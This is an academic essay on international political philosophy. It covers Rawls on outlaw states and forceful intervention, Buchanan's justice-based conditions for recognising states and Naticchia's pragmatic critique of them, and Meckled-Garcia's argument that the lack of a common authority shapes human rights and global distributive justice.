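**An outlaw state** can be one that attacks its neighbours or one that leaves them alone but violates a minority's rights as a matter of policy. It owes its people the same human rights as any other society does. Well-ordered peoples, whether liberal or decent, may act against it. Rawls expects them to begin by exposing its conduct in their common forum. If that fails, they can refuse it economic help and exclude it from beneficial arrangements, which amounts to outcasting.

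To test when force is justified, Rawls imagines a developed society like the Aztecs' that threatens no law-abiding people but enslaves its lower class and sacrifices some of them in its temples. Other societies should first try to persuade it that it cannot take part in international cooperation on these terms. If the offences are egregious and sanctions have no effect, he thinks forceful intervention would be called for. He admits that other societies have no real way to influence a primitive society that has no contact with them.

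Those who fight an outlaw state must themselves respect the human rights of enemy soldiers and civilians as far as possible. They must not attack civilians directly except in a supreme emergency, such as the one Britain faced when it stood alone against Nazi Germany. After the war, they must let the defeated society have a well-ordered government of its own.

Some societies are not aggressive, but they are not well-ordered either, because they lack the resources or political traditions that a decent government needs. Rawls calls these burdened societies. Well-ordered peoples owe them help but may not use force to change their political culture.

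### Does every violation license force?

John Tasioulas reads Rawls as holding that sufficiently extensive and persistent violations of human rights justify forceful intervention in principle, though other conditions, such as a reasonable chance of success, may also apply. Katzer disputes this reading. Rawls says that respect for human rights rules out intervention, but it does not follow that every violation permits intervention. Katzer also finds it implausible that Rawls would approve of coercion to protect the practice of a particular religion, which is on Rawls's list of human rights. Finally, Rawls asks liberal peoples to give decent peoples respect as well as freedom from coercion, so a society that violates human rights might lose some of that respect without becoming a legitimate target for force.

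Katzer is right that violations do not automatically justify force. But Rawls counts diplomatic and economic sanctions as forceful intervention and reserves armies for grave cases. He would much more plausibly support an embargo over religious persecution than an invasion. His Aztec example also shows that he accepted military force against an offender that violated rights but threatened nobody abroad. It remains unclear whether violating each right on the list could by itself justify an invasion. The question may rarely arise in practice, because a government that seriously tries to stamp out a religion usually ends up imprisoning and killing people.

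Wilkins (2007), in *Principles for The Law of Peoples*, argues that the eight principles need a lexical order, in which a lower principle applies only once a society has satisfied the higher ones. He places human rights above non-intervention, so a government is protected from intervention only if it honours human rights. Peoples could use this order to decide which principle to follow when two conflict, which they cannot do with Rawls's numbered list. Applied strictly, though, the order would remove a country's protection after a fairly minor violation, whereas Rawls allows intervention only after a grave one. Wilkins also points to practical difficulties with intervening on behalf of human rights. He concludes that the parties have to select and rank principles, although Rawls thought they only had to interpret them.

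The dispute about force also affects how long the list of human rights should be. Katzer thinks the best case for a short list is the value of a people's self-determination, but that this case weakens once it is clear when others may enforce the rights. If every human right could justify an invasion, a very short list would be sensible. If some rights justify only criticism or a refusal to cooperate, adding them would threaten self-determination much less.

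### Would the arrangement last?

Realists, who explain international politics by the pursuit of power, doubt that states would keep such rules for long. The political scientist Robert Gilpin, whom Rawls quotes, held that international relations had always been a struggle for wealth and power between independent actors in anarchy. If he is right, the law of peoples will last only as long as the balance of forces behind it. Rawls calls this kind of peace a *modus vivendi*. He hopes instead for stability "for the right reasons", in which peoples keep the rules partly out of loyalty to them.

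Rawls's main evidence is the peace between democracies. Firmly established liberal societies, he says, have not fought one another since 1800, though they have often fought other states. He attributes this to their domestic institutions. Democracies can get what they need through trade, have no state religion to spread and do not take their self-respect from ruling others. If he is right, a society's character affects how it behaves abroad even without a common authority, and Gilpin's account is too simple.

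However, the evidence from peace between democracies is weaker than it seems. One study used to support it counted a country as a democracy if at least a tenth of its adults took part in politics and it had opposition parties and a parliament with real power. Rawls's own standard for a liberal people is far higher, and includes public financing of elections and basic health care for all. There may be no people that meets this standard and has a record to check. Rawls concedes that the United States helped to overthrow democracies in Chile, Guatemala and Iran, and blames defects in American democracy. He may be right, but if every failure counts as proof that a democracy was defective, no failure could count against the theory. Besides, a long peace between democracies is evidence that they keep the rule against aggression, not that they will make sacrifices to protect people in other countries.

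Rawls was aware of this last problem. He thought that people's concern for one another naturally weakens across distance and differences of culture, and that political leaders have to work against this. At first, peoples might enforce the law only because outlaw states threaten them. Over time, cooperation could lead them to care about and make sacrifices for one another. Even if this happens, it offers little in the meantime to the victims of a tyranny that threatens no other state, since self-interest gives outsiders no reason to rescue them.

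Rawls also accepted Raymond Aron's point that peace between satisfied societies lasts only if it includes all of them, because one strong expansionist state can restart the cycle of war. He had ruled out a world state, so he wanted well-ordered peoples to develop new institutions to restrain outlaw states, and to keep some nuclear weapons for as long as such states existed. He did not think that every conflict had a peaceful solution. An expansionist society could accept the law of peoples only as a truce, and the alternatives would be domination by one side or a peace of exhaustion. Enforcing the law against such a state therefore depends on the strength of the coalition willing to fight for it.

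## How does Buchanan use recognition of states to back human rights?

Rawls relied on well-ordered peoples to restrain outlaw states through criticism, refusal to cooperate and, in grave cases, war. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan proposed a sanction that doesn't require military force. Governments already decide which entities to recognize as states, and he argued that they should recognize only those that meet a minimum standard of justice, above all respect for basic human rights.

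Lawyers call this acceptance recognition. An entity may have a territory, a working government and independence from outside control without being a state in the legal sense. According to *Recognizing States and Governments* (Naticchia, 2005), recognition gives it a right to territorial integrity, a right against interference in its internal affairs, the power to make treaties and, within limits, the right to enforce law in its territory. A breakaway province that runs its own police and schools can collect taxes without recognition. But until other states recognize it, it cannot join an aviation treaty, and the government it left can send troops back without invading another state.

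Because each government grants recognition separately, many can withhold it from a new regime at once without a common authority to organise them. This is a form of outcasting, since it denies the regime something it cannot make for itself, however many soldiers it has. Governments usually lose little by withholding recognition, whereas they lose trade by joining an embargo. Green, in *Successful Secession and the Value of International Recognition*, reports a strong positive correlation between the secession movements that receive recognition and those that end in independent states. That is some evidence that withholding recognition harms those denied it, though governments may also prefer to recognise movements that are already winning.

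### The conditions for recognition

Buchanan set out the theory in *Recognitional legitimacy and the state system* (1999) and drew on it in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002). The later article asks when anyone is morally justified in wielding political power, i.e. in trying to monopolise the making, application and enforcement of law in a territory. Buchanan's answer is that whoever does so must:

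- do a credible job of protecting at least the most basic human rights of everyone under its power;
- protect them by means that themselves respect those rights;
- not be a usurper, meaning someone who took power by wrongly deposing a legitimate ruler.

A regime that stopped kidnappings by torturing suspects would fail the second condition. Buchanan's account of recognition, which Naticchia describes as "justice-based", requires minimal justice towards outsiders as well as at home.

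None of this depends on the regime's agreement. Buchanan derives the conditions from the Robust Natural Duty of Justice, a duty on every person to help ensure, at reasonable cost, that all people have access to institutions that protect their basic human rights. A bystander might be able to prevent a murder by signalling to a nearby policeman, at no risk or inconvenience to herself. If she does nothing, she can hardly claim to regard the victim as an equal merely because she is not the murderer. Human rights protect interests so important that nobody may violate these rights even for a large gain to society, and Buchanan finds it implausible that the same interests give people no duty to prevent violations by others. Protecting everyone's rights requires institutions, so people have a duty to support or build them.

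This gives Buchanan an answer to Rawls's problem with outlaw states. The people who run a state have the duty as persons, so they have it whether or not their state has signed anything. Buchanan rejects consent as the source of such duties, because no state has the consent of everyone it governs and because consenting to a government cannot oblige anyone to do something grossly immoral on its orders. He also argues that people can have decisive reason to comply with a law, such as one against murder, even if they owe no obedience to whoever made it. If he is right, states can have binding duties without a world government. But his argument starts from the moral equality of persons, the kind of premise that Rawls had tried to do without, and a junta that thinks some of its subjects count for less will reject it.

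Buchanan concedes that a duty to support rights-protecting institutions does not entitle any particular agent to coerce people on behalf of those institutions. In a democracy, voters choose who may do so, but nobody has elected one state to judge the others. Withholding recognition partly avoids this problem because a government that does so is choosing whom to deal with rather than ruling anyone, although the consequences for those denied recognition can be severe.

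### Must a recognised state be a democracy?

Naticchia reads Buchanan's 1999 article as excluding every state that is not a democracy, since it made minimal democracy a condition of recognition. A standard that excludes all these states can hardly be neutral between political systems. Naticchia adds that a broad enough idea of minimal democracy could include something like a loya jirga, the traditional Afghan grand assembly.

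In 2002 Buchanan required democracy only where it is feasible. If a country has institutions through which people can choose their government, or could create them without excessive risk to basic rights, only a government chosen through them is legitimate. Where civil war has destroyed such institutions, a ruler who meets the other conditions has what Buchanan calls minimal legitimacy.

According to Naticchia, Buchanan's 2004 book, *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination*, still treats minimal democracy as part of minimal justice. But it allows recognition of states that are not democratic and cannot soon become so, provided the benefits of recognition would help them develop democratic institutions in the long run. *Introducing democracy across borders* (2010) cites the book for the idea that minimal democracy means holding authority accountable to protect human rights, and objects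 that this is too weak.

Naticchia found that the book relaxed the 1999 standard in other ways. A state need only make credible efforts to meet the minimum. A state whose constitution guarantees human rights can keep its recognition even while its government violates them. The standard applies only to future recognition decisions, so existing states do not have to meet it.

Buchanan wants democracy because political power always lets some people make and enforce rules for others, which needs justifying if everyone is equal. Good laws do not justify it, because the question is why these people and not others get to make them. Giving everyone an equal say in choosing the lawmakers partly answers that question. Buchanan makes allowances for societies that cannot yet be democratic, but not for those that could be and prefer another system. Rawls's imaginary Kazanistan, which consults every group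 but reserves the highest offices for Muslims, seems orderly enough to hold elections open to all. Its government would probably be illegitimate by Buchanan's 2002 standard, whereas Rawls wanted liberal peoples to respect it.

Buchanan's theory is less neutral than Scanlon's or Rawls's, and he openly describes his view of the state's purpose as liberal. *The Grounds of Institutional Moral Theory* argues that he actually relies on three incompatible foundations: human nature, liberal values, and values internal to existing institutions. Liberal values probably support elections most strongly, but they are also the foundation a one-party state has the least reason to accept.

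### After a coup

Suppose soldiers arrest a country's elected president and ask other governments to recognise them as its new government. The country is still a state, with the same borders and treaties, but recognition would entitle the soldiers to act for it abroad.

On Buchanan's conditions, foreign governments should ask whom the soldiers removed. If the president had won a fair election and protected basic rights, the soldiers are usurpers, however well they behave afterwards. If he had been running death squads, he was not a legitimate ruler, so deposing him was not usurpation. The soldiers' own conduct also matters, such as whether they keep the courts open or shoot protesters. Since the country had working elections until last week, they cannot claim that democracy is not feasible. They would have to restore the president or, if he had forfeited his claim to rule, hold an election.

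The answer would be different if a civil war had destroyed the courts and the electoral system. Buchanan offers no formula for choosing between armed groups in such a country, and admits that reasonable people may take opposite sides. But he accepts the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's point that one group may stand out simply because it already has more support than its rivals, and that people who want order and rights then have reason to back it.

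If the soldiers refuse to leave, other governments can keep dealing with the president's ambassadors and treat any agreements the soldiers sign as invalid. This hurts the soldiers most if they need foreign credit, but it may not be enough to remove them. After the army overthrew President Aristide of Haiti in 1991, almost no government recognised the new rulers, yet they stayed in power for three years despite an embargo and gave way only when an American invasion was imminent.

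Other governments could go further and stop recognising the state itself. Naticchia takes a justice-based account to imply that they should withdraw recognition from the government first, and from the state only if it persistently fails to protect basic rights. But withdrawing recognition from the state would be a poor way to help the people who live there, because its neighbours would no longer have to respect its borders. The recent withdrawals that *Recognition of States in International Law* (2024) analyses concern entities whose statehood was already in dispute, so an established state that tortures prisoners has little reason to fear losing its statehood.

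### Naticchia's pragmatic alternative

Naticchia argued that governments should recognise an entity if and only if cooperating with and supporting it would be the best means to global peace and justice, whether or not the entity itself is minimally just. His main evidence is the cooperation that a strict standard would have ruled out. When the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq for invading Kuwait in 1990, the coalition included Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria, all of which failed the 1999 standard as he interprets it. Kuwait failed too, since only men over 21, about 3.5 per cent of the population, could vote. On a strict reading, then, Kuwait did not deserve recognition as a state when Iraq invaded it. Neither Egypt nor Israel would have qualified when they made peace in 1978–79. In May 2004 African countries supplied 14,020 of the United Nations' 55,470 peacekeepers, but the four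 that passed even a weaker standard supplied only 2,574.

If a strict standard excludes too many states, Buchanan can lower it, as he did in 2004. Naticchia replies that the standard then no longer measures justice, because practical need determines how strict it is. He thinks it would be more honest to say that a state is unjust but that others must recognise it anyway.

Buchanan answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Rule-governed institutions versus act-consequentialism* (1999), which contrasts institutions that follow rules with judging each act by its consequences. The difference matters for sanctions because a general who knows the rule in advance knows what he will lose by staging a coup, whereas one who expects other governments to weigh each case can hope to make himself useful to them. Naticchia responded that a pragmatist can also adopt rules, because they make decisions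 more predictable and impartial. He would even refuse recognition to extremely unjust entities, because he thinks they have little interest in the further benefits that might induce them to reform. He and Buchanan could therefore support similar rules in many cases, but they disagree about whether injustice counts against recognition in its own right. Buchanan thinks it does, because a government that recognises an unjust regime supports its hold on power and so becomes an accomplice.

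Buchanan also replies that a theory of recognition must not be so utopian that nobody takes it seriously. He accepts that moral progress requires recognising many states that fall below the minimum, which is why he exempted existing states. Naticchia objects that the exemption protects very unjust states that are already recognised while shutting out new ones that may be better. There is a case for the exemption, since withdrawing recognition from dozens of states at once could wreck the institutions that restrain them. But the exemption greatly reduces what Buchanan's sanction can do for human rights, because most governments that violate them run states that other countries recognised long ago.

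### Who decides, and for what reasons?

Each government decides for itself whether to recognise a state, so the system lacks the official body for determining breaches that Hart considered so important. In 2008 the United States recognised Kosovo but not South Ossetia or Abkhazia, and Russia did the opposite. *Recognition of states* (2011) suggests that political convenience has influenced recent practice more than legal norms have, and calls for new factual and moral criteria.

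Buchanan's 2004 book denies that a state may conduct its foreign policy solely in its national interest. But a government that wants a junta's oil can still recognise the junta and leave others to uphold the standard. One powerful patron may supply enough loans and weapons for the junta to withstand everybody else's refusal. Governments that withhold recognition therefore need assurance that others will too, much as the factory owners did in their boycott. The sanction demands little of the governments that impose it, but this helps only where nobody has much to gain by recognising the junta. Choe's more general complaint, in *Just International Normative Structure*, is that Buchanan's theory contains no mechanism for putting its norms into effect. This is a little unfair, because recognition is itself a mechanism, but the theory does not ensure that governments use it for the right reasons.

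*Justice and Recognizing the Rights of States* proposes to unbundle the rights that recognition confers, so that each is judged separately on moral and legal grounds and legitimacy becomes a matter of degree. For example, other countries could deny a junta the power to borrow in the country's name while still respecting the country's borders. This would let them use the sanction against established states without exposing those states' people to invasion, and it would keep unjust governments in the negotiations, where Naticchia wants them. It would also give self-interested governments more decisions to bargain over. The article therefore considers when international institutions, rather than individual states, should have the power to grant or withhold these rights.

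*Statehood as Political Community* (2024) raises a more basic objection. It rejects the view that a morally plausible theory of how states come into being must include a test of governmental legitimacy. If that is right, other states may have reason to refuse a bad government's ambassadors, but they should not deny that its country is a state because the government is bad.

### Rawls's vanished world

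When a state's rights depend on acceptance by other states, it is hard to picture states as separate societies that meet only at their borders. Buchanan criticised Rawls for assuming this picture. The subtitle of *Rawls's Law of Peoples* (2000) describes Rawls's principles as "rules for a vanished Westphalian world", a reference to the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which is associated with self-contained sovereign states.

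Buchanan accepted that representatives of peoples might be a plausible way to choose principles between states, but he thought they would choose different principles from Rawls's if they knew two facts. The first is that there is a global basic structure, a set of worldwide institutions, such as the rules of trade and lending, that shape how well people can live. A representative who knew this would want principles for sharing the benefits fairly, and Rawls has none beyond the duty to help burdened societies. The second is that a state's population is usually not one people. A representative of Iraq would have to speak for both Arabs and Kurds, so he would want principles for conflicts between groups inside a state, which Rawls also omits. Many of the worst human rights violations are attacks by a government on a minority, so this omission leaves out much of what the principles are for, even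 though Rawls could defend it as a simplification to make a start.

In *Reciprocal legitimation* (2011), Buchanan argued that states and international institutions can make each other legitimate. He claimed that a state's right to rule its own citizens depends partly on whether it respects the human rights of people in other states, whereas philosophers usually judge a state's legitimacy only by its relationship with its own citizens. Taking part in international institutions can strengthen a state's legitimacy, and an institution that improves states in this way becomes more legitimate itself.

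States and international institutions can support each other's legitimacy without circularity if each really improves the other by some independent standard. A court that hears complaints from a state's prisoners makes their treatment less dependent on their jailers' goodwill, regardless of the court's origins. A state that joins the court but ignores its rulings gains no legitimacy by joining. In *The Legitimacy of the International Legal System* (2004), a chapter of his book, Buchanan denied that state consent could make the system legitimate, and argued that majority voting among states was not the way to make it democratic.

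### What the legal system is for

Buchanan's *The Heart of Human Rights* (2013) turns from the entry of new states to the law that applies to all states. Buchanan (2018) explains in *Reply to Talbott, Ackerly, Kelly, and Risse* that the book evaluates the whole system of international human rights law, including its institutions. It argues against what he calls the Mirroring View, which holds that a legal human right must normally be backed by a moral human right, one that people would have even without any law.

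Buchanan's main example is the right to health. *Human Rights Law Without Natural Moral Rights* (Cruft, 2015), a review of the book, sets out his argument that a moral right has to rest on what it does for the person who holds it. But the legal right to health requires governments to run vaccination programmes large enough to stop a disease from spreading, which cost a great deal and restrict many people's freedom. No single person's interest is important enough to justify such a programme. It is justified because it serves millions, so the legal right cannot simply copy a moral right of each individual.

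Buchanan justifies the system instead by what it achieves. Among other things, it helps people to lead at least minimally good lives, affirms their equal status, improves national bills of rights and lets independent bodies judge claims against a state. He also thinks the present order of states cannot be justified without it. That order gives whoever controls a territory the right to sell its resources and borrow in its name, and respect for human rights is the least that the rest of the world can demand in return. Unlike the conditions for recognition in the 2004 book, this demand applies to existing states as much as to new ones.

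Cruft doubts that equal status is a purpose separate from protecting well-being. Buchanan had argued that a well-paid woman who earns less than her male colleagues can still lead a good life, so a ban on discrimination must do more than protect well-being. Cruft points out that some victims of torture also recover and lead good lives. Like other rights, a right against discrimination makes a good life more likely without guaranteeing it.

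A defender of the Mirroring View could also say that the right to health builds on simpler moral rights, such as a right not to be infected with a disease by others. Cruft thinks this would make vaccination programmes look less urgent than they are. But he shares David Luban's worry about abandoning the view. People rally behind human rights because they think these rights protect something basic about being human, and nobody would found an organisation to defend transnational legal claim rights. Cruft concludes, uneasily, that Buchanan's argument still has force.

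Buchanan also has to explain why an individual state must obey a system that is merely useful, since the system's benefits might survive if one government quietly ignored the rules. Cruft offers part of an answer. He criticises Buchanan for suggesting that, when a legal duty is justified, people can owe it to someone legally but not morally. Someone who paints graffiti on a barn wrongs its owner, even if the law created the owner's property right. Similarly, a government that denies a prisoner a legal protection may wrong that prisoner, whatever happens to the system as a whole.

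Buchanan argues that the bodies that monitor human rights treaties can be legitimate even though they have no power to enforce them. He understands legitimacy as a standard people settle on to agree which institutions deserve their support, since relying on coercion alone would be too burdensome. The right standard depends on the institution's job, so a committee that reviews reports on torture doesn't need a state's powers or the democratic accountability required of a state. He is much more doubtful about the Security Council, which is neither transparent nor accountable and has not lived up to its claim to protect people from major violations, but he thinks the rest of the system can be legitimate without it. A government that ignores the committee's findings still faces only the consequences that other governments are willing to impose.

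## Is it neutrality or the missing authority that keeps the list of human rights short?

Scanlon, Rawls and Buchanan all ask less of the world's states than a liberal constitution asks of a liberal state. Rawls's list of human rights, for example, allows the imaginary state of Kazanistan to reserve its highest offices for Muslims, which no liberal constitution could allow. In *International justice, human rights and neutrality*, the philosopher Saladin Meckled-Garcia thought that, at least for Rawls, the list is short because states have no common authority. He rejected the more obvious explanation, neutrality, which is that the list is short so that people with different politics can accept it.

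A list of human rights kept short out of respect for other ways of running a society should stay short even under a world government. But if the list is short because nobody can impose duties on every state, it could grow as international institutions become stronger.

Meckled-Garcia's argument has five steps:

1. Neutralists distinguish the rights that suit a liberal state from human rights proper, and ask less of non-liberal states so that differing political systems can accept the standard.
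2. Neutrality cannot by itself explain this difference. The neutralists' central arguments presuppose that the two cases deserve different treatment and do not justify it.
3. Only the purpose of human rights, as distinct from that of a liberal state's constitutional rights, explains the difference. We therefore have to ask what a theory of international justice is for.
4. For a theorist like Rawls, human rights guide a liberal state's foreign policy. They are not principles by which he expects all states to abide, because he accepts that no common third-party institution able to impose duties on all agents uniformly exists or can exist.
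5. This makes the theory conservative. Human rights merely indicate which states a liberal government may treat as legitimate, namely those whose institutions can be said to represent a people and do not rest on violence. A liberal society gives its own members more than that.

The complaint about neutrality covers all three philosophers, but the diagnosis of a missing authority names only Rawls as its example.

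### The same disagreement at home and abroad

If a fifth of the citizens of a liberal country believe that only members of their church should be judges, the country does not remove equal access to office from its constitution to stay neutral between them and everybody else. But when a whole society abroad runs its courts on the same belief, a neutral list of human rights leaves equal access out. The disagreement is the same in both cases, so something besides neutrality must explain why it shortens only the list of human rights.

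Rawls is open to this complaint because he said that the argument for toleration works in the same way among peoples as among citizens. At home, he thought a doctrine fully reasonable only if it accepted full and equal liberty of conscience. Among peoples, he also tolerated societies with "not fully unreasonable" doctrines, which allow some liberty of conscience but not equal liberty. The argument gives a different result abroad because he lowered the standard for entry. In *Human Rights, Liberalism, and Rawls's Law of Peoples*, Naticchia (1998) similarly objects that Rawls gives up the egalitarian principles at the centre of his domestic theory when he moves from individuals to peoples, and that the case for human rights then rests on a substantive precondition for joining the agreement.

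Rawls answered that his principles for a liberal society were not general ones. They do not apply to churches or universities, so we should not expect them to apply to every society either. This is a real reason for treating the two cases differently, but it concerns what kind of body a people is and how far it may run its own affairs. A critic can accept it and still conclude that neutrality is not what keeps the list of human rights short.

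The comparison with a church also has an obvious weakness, because a member can leave a church without leaving home. Rawls partly dealt with this by requiring decent societies to allow emigration and to help those who want to go. He admitted that a right to leave may seem pointless if no other country has to let people in, and replied that the right to marry also depends on finding somebody willing. That is true, but it does little for someone whose only remedy for second-class status is to move abroad.

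Herr (2022), in *Overlapping consensus view of human rights*, defends an explanation closer to neutrality. Herr reads Rawls's human rights as a "module" that fits into every acceptable doctrine, liberal or not, so each society can affirm them for its own reasons. On this reading, the list is short because it contains the minimum on which all well-functioning societies ought to agree. Herr thinks Rawls was looking for rights that people could justify from many points of view, and that Cohen was mistaken to treat the list as an example of substantive minimalism, which confines human rights to a few protections.

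But the overlap between the doctrines depends on which ones count as acceptable. They share a long list of rights if only liberal doctrines count, but freedom from slavery drops off the list if a doctrine that permits slavery is included. Herr therefore has to argue separately that decent peoples deserve a place in the agreement, by defending their view of persons as moral members of groups. If that defence succeeds, it supplies the justification that Meckled-Garcia found missing. It is still an argument for respecting certain societies, and the short list follows from that argument.

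### Does Rawls address only liberal governments?

Several passages support the foreign-policy reading. Rawls wrote that the law of peoples "concerns what the foreign policy of a reasonably just liberal people should be", and that this concern is implicit throughout the book. He also remarked that the principle requiring peoples to honour human rights is superfluous in a society of well-ordered peoples. The peoples who agree to it already honour human rights by definition, so it gives them nothing new to do at home. In practice, the principle matters mainly as a guide to dealing with outsiders, much as Meckled-Garcia claims.

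Other passages count against the reading. Rawls said that human rights bind outlaw states too, and have moral force "whether or not they are supported locally". In a footnote, he agreed with the political theorist Peter Jones, who had interpreted an earlier version of the theory, that liberal and decent peoples would recognise and enforce these rights. But he said it was unclear whether Jones also saw them as applying to outlaw states. Rawls's long-term goal was for every society to honour the law of peoples, so that human rights would be secure everywhere. It would be strange to have that goal while expecting nothing of other states. He also called the law of peoples "universal in reach", but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, since he meant that it could be extended to supply principles for every political subject.

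Herr complains that some of Rawls's defenders have made human rights a "handmaiden to liberal foreign policy", and points out that Rawls derived his foreign policy from principles that free and equal peoples share. Herr is arguing against the view that Rawls was offering oppressive regimes a pragmatic truce, but the point also applies to the foreign-policy reading, because principles that come before foreign policy cannot merely be instructions for diplomats.

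The two sets of passages are compatible. Suppose a manual requires factory inspectors to close any factory with an unguarded press. Only inspectors use the manual, but the instruction would make no sense unless owners had a duty to guard their presses. The manual would also be shorter than the full safety code, because closing a factory is too drastic a response to minor faults such as a loose handrail. Rawls can similarly use his list to specify when outsiders may interfere, while presupposing that the government they interfere with has a duty. Meckled-Garcia is right about how Rawls uses the list, but he goes too far if he means that only liberal governments have the duties.

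Meckled-Garcia's account of the resulting standard also needs correcting. In Rawls's theory, institutions that represent a people are part of decency, which requires more than respect for human rights. A benevolent king who consults nobody, for example, still honours human rights. Human rights alone therefore require even less than he says, which strengthens his charge of conservatism.

The charge is less convincing against Rawls's idea of decency. For example, he suggests that where women have long suffered abuse that violates their human rights, most members of the bodies representing them should be people whose rights were violated. Many existing governments would find that radical. Rawls thought that, by very high standards, the world contains neither decent hierarchical peoples nor reasonably just democratic ones.

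### Would a world authority lengthen Rawls's list?

Meckled-Garcia also thinks Rawls gave human rights this limited purpose because he accepted that there could be no common authority. But Rawls argued that a world government would be despotic or fragile, not that it was impossible, and he wanted international organisations that could condemn and sanction any society. We can test Meckled-Garcia's claim by imagining that somebody has answered Rawls's objections to a world authority, and asking whether Rawls would then have asked more of non-liberal states.

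Most of the evidence suggests that Rawls would keep the list short even if a world authority could enforce a longer one. He considered whether an ideal version of the United Nations should offer its members incentives to become more liberal. This would involve no force, and the organisation would presumably have the means to do it. He rejected the idea because it would cause serious conflict between members. He also said that decent societies should be spared sanctions partly because their institutions deserve respect, and not only because sanctions might be imposed by mistake. And he regarded self-determination as an important good for a people. All these reasons would still apply if an honest and competent world authority existed.

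Rawls would have accepted a demand for democracy everywhere if non-liberal governments had proved nearly always oppressive. He noted that the Copenhagen Convention of 1990 had defended democratic rights as a means of protecting other rights. But proof that non-liberal governments are nearly always oppressive could come with or without a world authority.

One passage in Rawls supports Meckled-Garcia. When Rawls explained why his parties start from the equality of peoples, he observed that in the international case persons "are not under one but many governments". If everyone lived under a single government, its laws would shape their lives as a state's laws do now, and his principles of equal citizenship would seem to apply to all of them. So the absence of a common government helps explain why Rawls has a separate agreement between peoples.

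In Rawls's case, the missing authority makes room for a second list of human rights, but his views about toleration and self-determination keep that list short. Someone could accept that there are many governments, reject Rawls's respect for decent societies, and demand that every state grant full liberal rights or face trade sanctions. Their list would be long even without a world authority behind them.

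### How well does the diagnosis fit Scanlon and Buchanan?

Scanlon's essay fits the foreign-policy reading only superficially. It starts from foreign policy, but his minimum standards apply even to countries that do not recognise them, so he did expect other states to comply. He based his case for a short list on the difference between a minimum and an ideal, and on the agreement between constitutions. That case does not depend on the lack of a world authority, because a world court could use the same minimum.

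The complaint about neutrality is more damaging to Scanlon. Constitutions can show which rights are uncontroversial, but a liberal state does not restrict its own citizens to those rights. Scanlon must therefore explain why outsiders should limit themselves to uncontroversial rights. The most plausible reason is that they are outsiders deciding whether to withhold aid, and that is a reason about what human rights are for.

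Buchanan's theory of recognition also guides foreign policy, since governments decide whom to recognise. But he derived the duty behind it from what every person owes to every other, so the duty does not depend on a world government. The missing authority affects his choice of remedy, because separate governments would have less need to refuse recognition to unjust rulers if a central body could remove them. The missing authority does not shorten his list of rights, and he asked for elections wherever they were feasible. Herr counts him among the critics who think Rawls's list is too short. Grouping him with Rawls as a neutralist therefore hides their disagreement about the length of the list, which Meckled-Garcia wanted to explain.

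In his later work, Buchanan came closer to Meckled-Garcia's view that the purpose of human rights determines their content. He justified legal human rights by what the legal system achieves, and denied that they are simply "moral human rights in legal dress", a description that Besson quotes in *International Human Rights Law and Mirrors*. This purpose supported a generous list that included a right to health, so an account based on purpose need not be conservative. Rawls's is conservative because he took the purpose of human rights to be marking the limits of what other peoples must tolerate.

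### Can there be a duty that nobody is able to carry out?

In 2008 Meckled-Garcia made the absence of an authority central to his own argument about distributive justice. Distributive justice concerns how the benefits and burdens of living together, such as income and opportunities, should be shared. Cosmopolitans hold that all people belong to one moral community, and many of them conclude that demanding principles of equality apply worldwide.

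Meckled-Garcia objected that such people describe an outcome without asking who should bring it about. He argues in *On the very idea of cosmopolitan justice*, whose abstract is on PhilPeople, that a principle counts as a real principle of justice only if it identifies an agent and justifies giving that agent the task. He compares the agent to the grammatical subject of a sentence. "Shall give every child an equal chance in life" is not yet a rule, because it doesn't specify who must do it.

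Ronzoni and Valentini, in *Global Justice and the Role of the State*, express the point with a formula. A claim of justice has four parts:

*R is entitled to O against D on grounds G.*

Here R is the right-holder, O is what the right-holder is entitled to, D is the duty-bearer and G is the reason. If a French child has a right to equal opportunity, D is the French state. Global egalitarians can say that R is every human being, O is equal access to social and economic goods, and G is perhaps our common humanity. According to Meckled-Garcia, they have nobody to name as D.

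The duty to secure a fair distribution cannot simply fall on everyone, because fairness depends on the combined effects of millions of transactions. If people in a town buy, sell and bequeath property honestly for fifty years, one family may still end up owning most of the houses. No individual buyer could have foreseen this or prevented it by being more scrupulous. A government can notice the pattern and correct it with taxes and public housing. It can also tell each person what share to pay. Meckled-Garcia writes that such duties are "not assignable in the absence of an authority". No institution can do this for the whole world. Since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, the global principle has no duty-bearer and does not apply.

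Being able to secure a good is also not enough. Meckled-Garcia asks both what goods an agent could secure and what would justify its carrying burdens for others. A powerful country might be able to seize its neighbours' wealth and share it out equally, but that would not make it the right agent to do so.

Meckled-Garcia (2011) argues in *International law and the limits of global justice* that social justice requires a special kind of governing authority, and that international law cannot be one because of its statist character. He also does not think existing international institutions together form such an authority. But he accepts that other moral principles apply worldwide. Every state can respect and assist others, and an existing body such as the World Trade Organization can adopt fair rules for trade.

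An agent in this sense must be able to do what the duty requires, while an enforcer imposes consequences for failing to do it. Meckled-Garcia made this distinction himself. In a 2005 paper listed on PhilPeople, he criticised the philosopher Susan James for defining rights as "enforceable claims", partly because this makes it hard to explain how anyone could violate a right. If rights existed only where somebody could enforce them, torturing a prisoner whom no court could help would not violate the prisoner's rights.

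The argument from 2008 therefore does not undermine the duty not to torture. Every government that holds prisoners can refrain from torturing them, so the duty has an agent even if nobody will punish a breach. The right to subsistence, which is on Rawls's list, is more vulnerable to the argument. In another paper, Meckled-Garcia argues that a claim to subsistence goods may be a claim against institutions that can share out benefits and burdens, in which case it is a claim to a fair share. If people hold the claim regardless of such institutions, he thinks no plausible principle can define it. A hungry person in a country with a working government can make the claim against that government. If the government has collapsed, it is much less clear which foreigners owe her food, and how much.

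The need for a suitable agent might also explain why international human rights law makes only states and state-like bodies responsible for abuses. As Meckled-Garcia notes in another paper, many activists and philosophers find this irrational, since a multinational company can do just as much harm. One possible answer is that a company can stop harming people but cannot divide burdens fairly among a whole population. That would justify giving companies fewer duties than states, but it would hardly justify giving them none.

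### Cosmopolitan replies

Cosmopolitans commonly reply that finding an agent is only a practical matter, and that a distribution can be unjust even when nobody can correct it. Ronzoni and Valentini defend a cautious version of this reply. They concede that without a duty-bearer, nobody strictly has the rights that global egalitarians describe, but they argue that egalitarian principles can still be used to evaluate the world and to show that the lack of a suitable institution is morally regrettable.

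Meckled-Garcia returned to the dispute in *Two concepts of justice – and of its scope* (2016). As the title suggests, the two sides may mean different things by "justice", with one judging outcomes and the other asking what somebody must do. Cosmopolitans are free to use the word for outcomes, but a binding duty has to give some actor a decisive reason to act, which a regrettable state of affairs does not do by itself.

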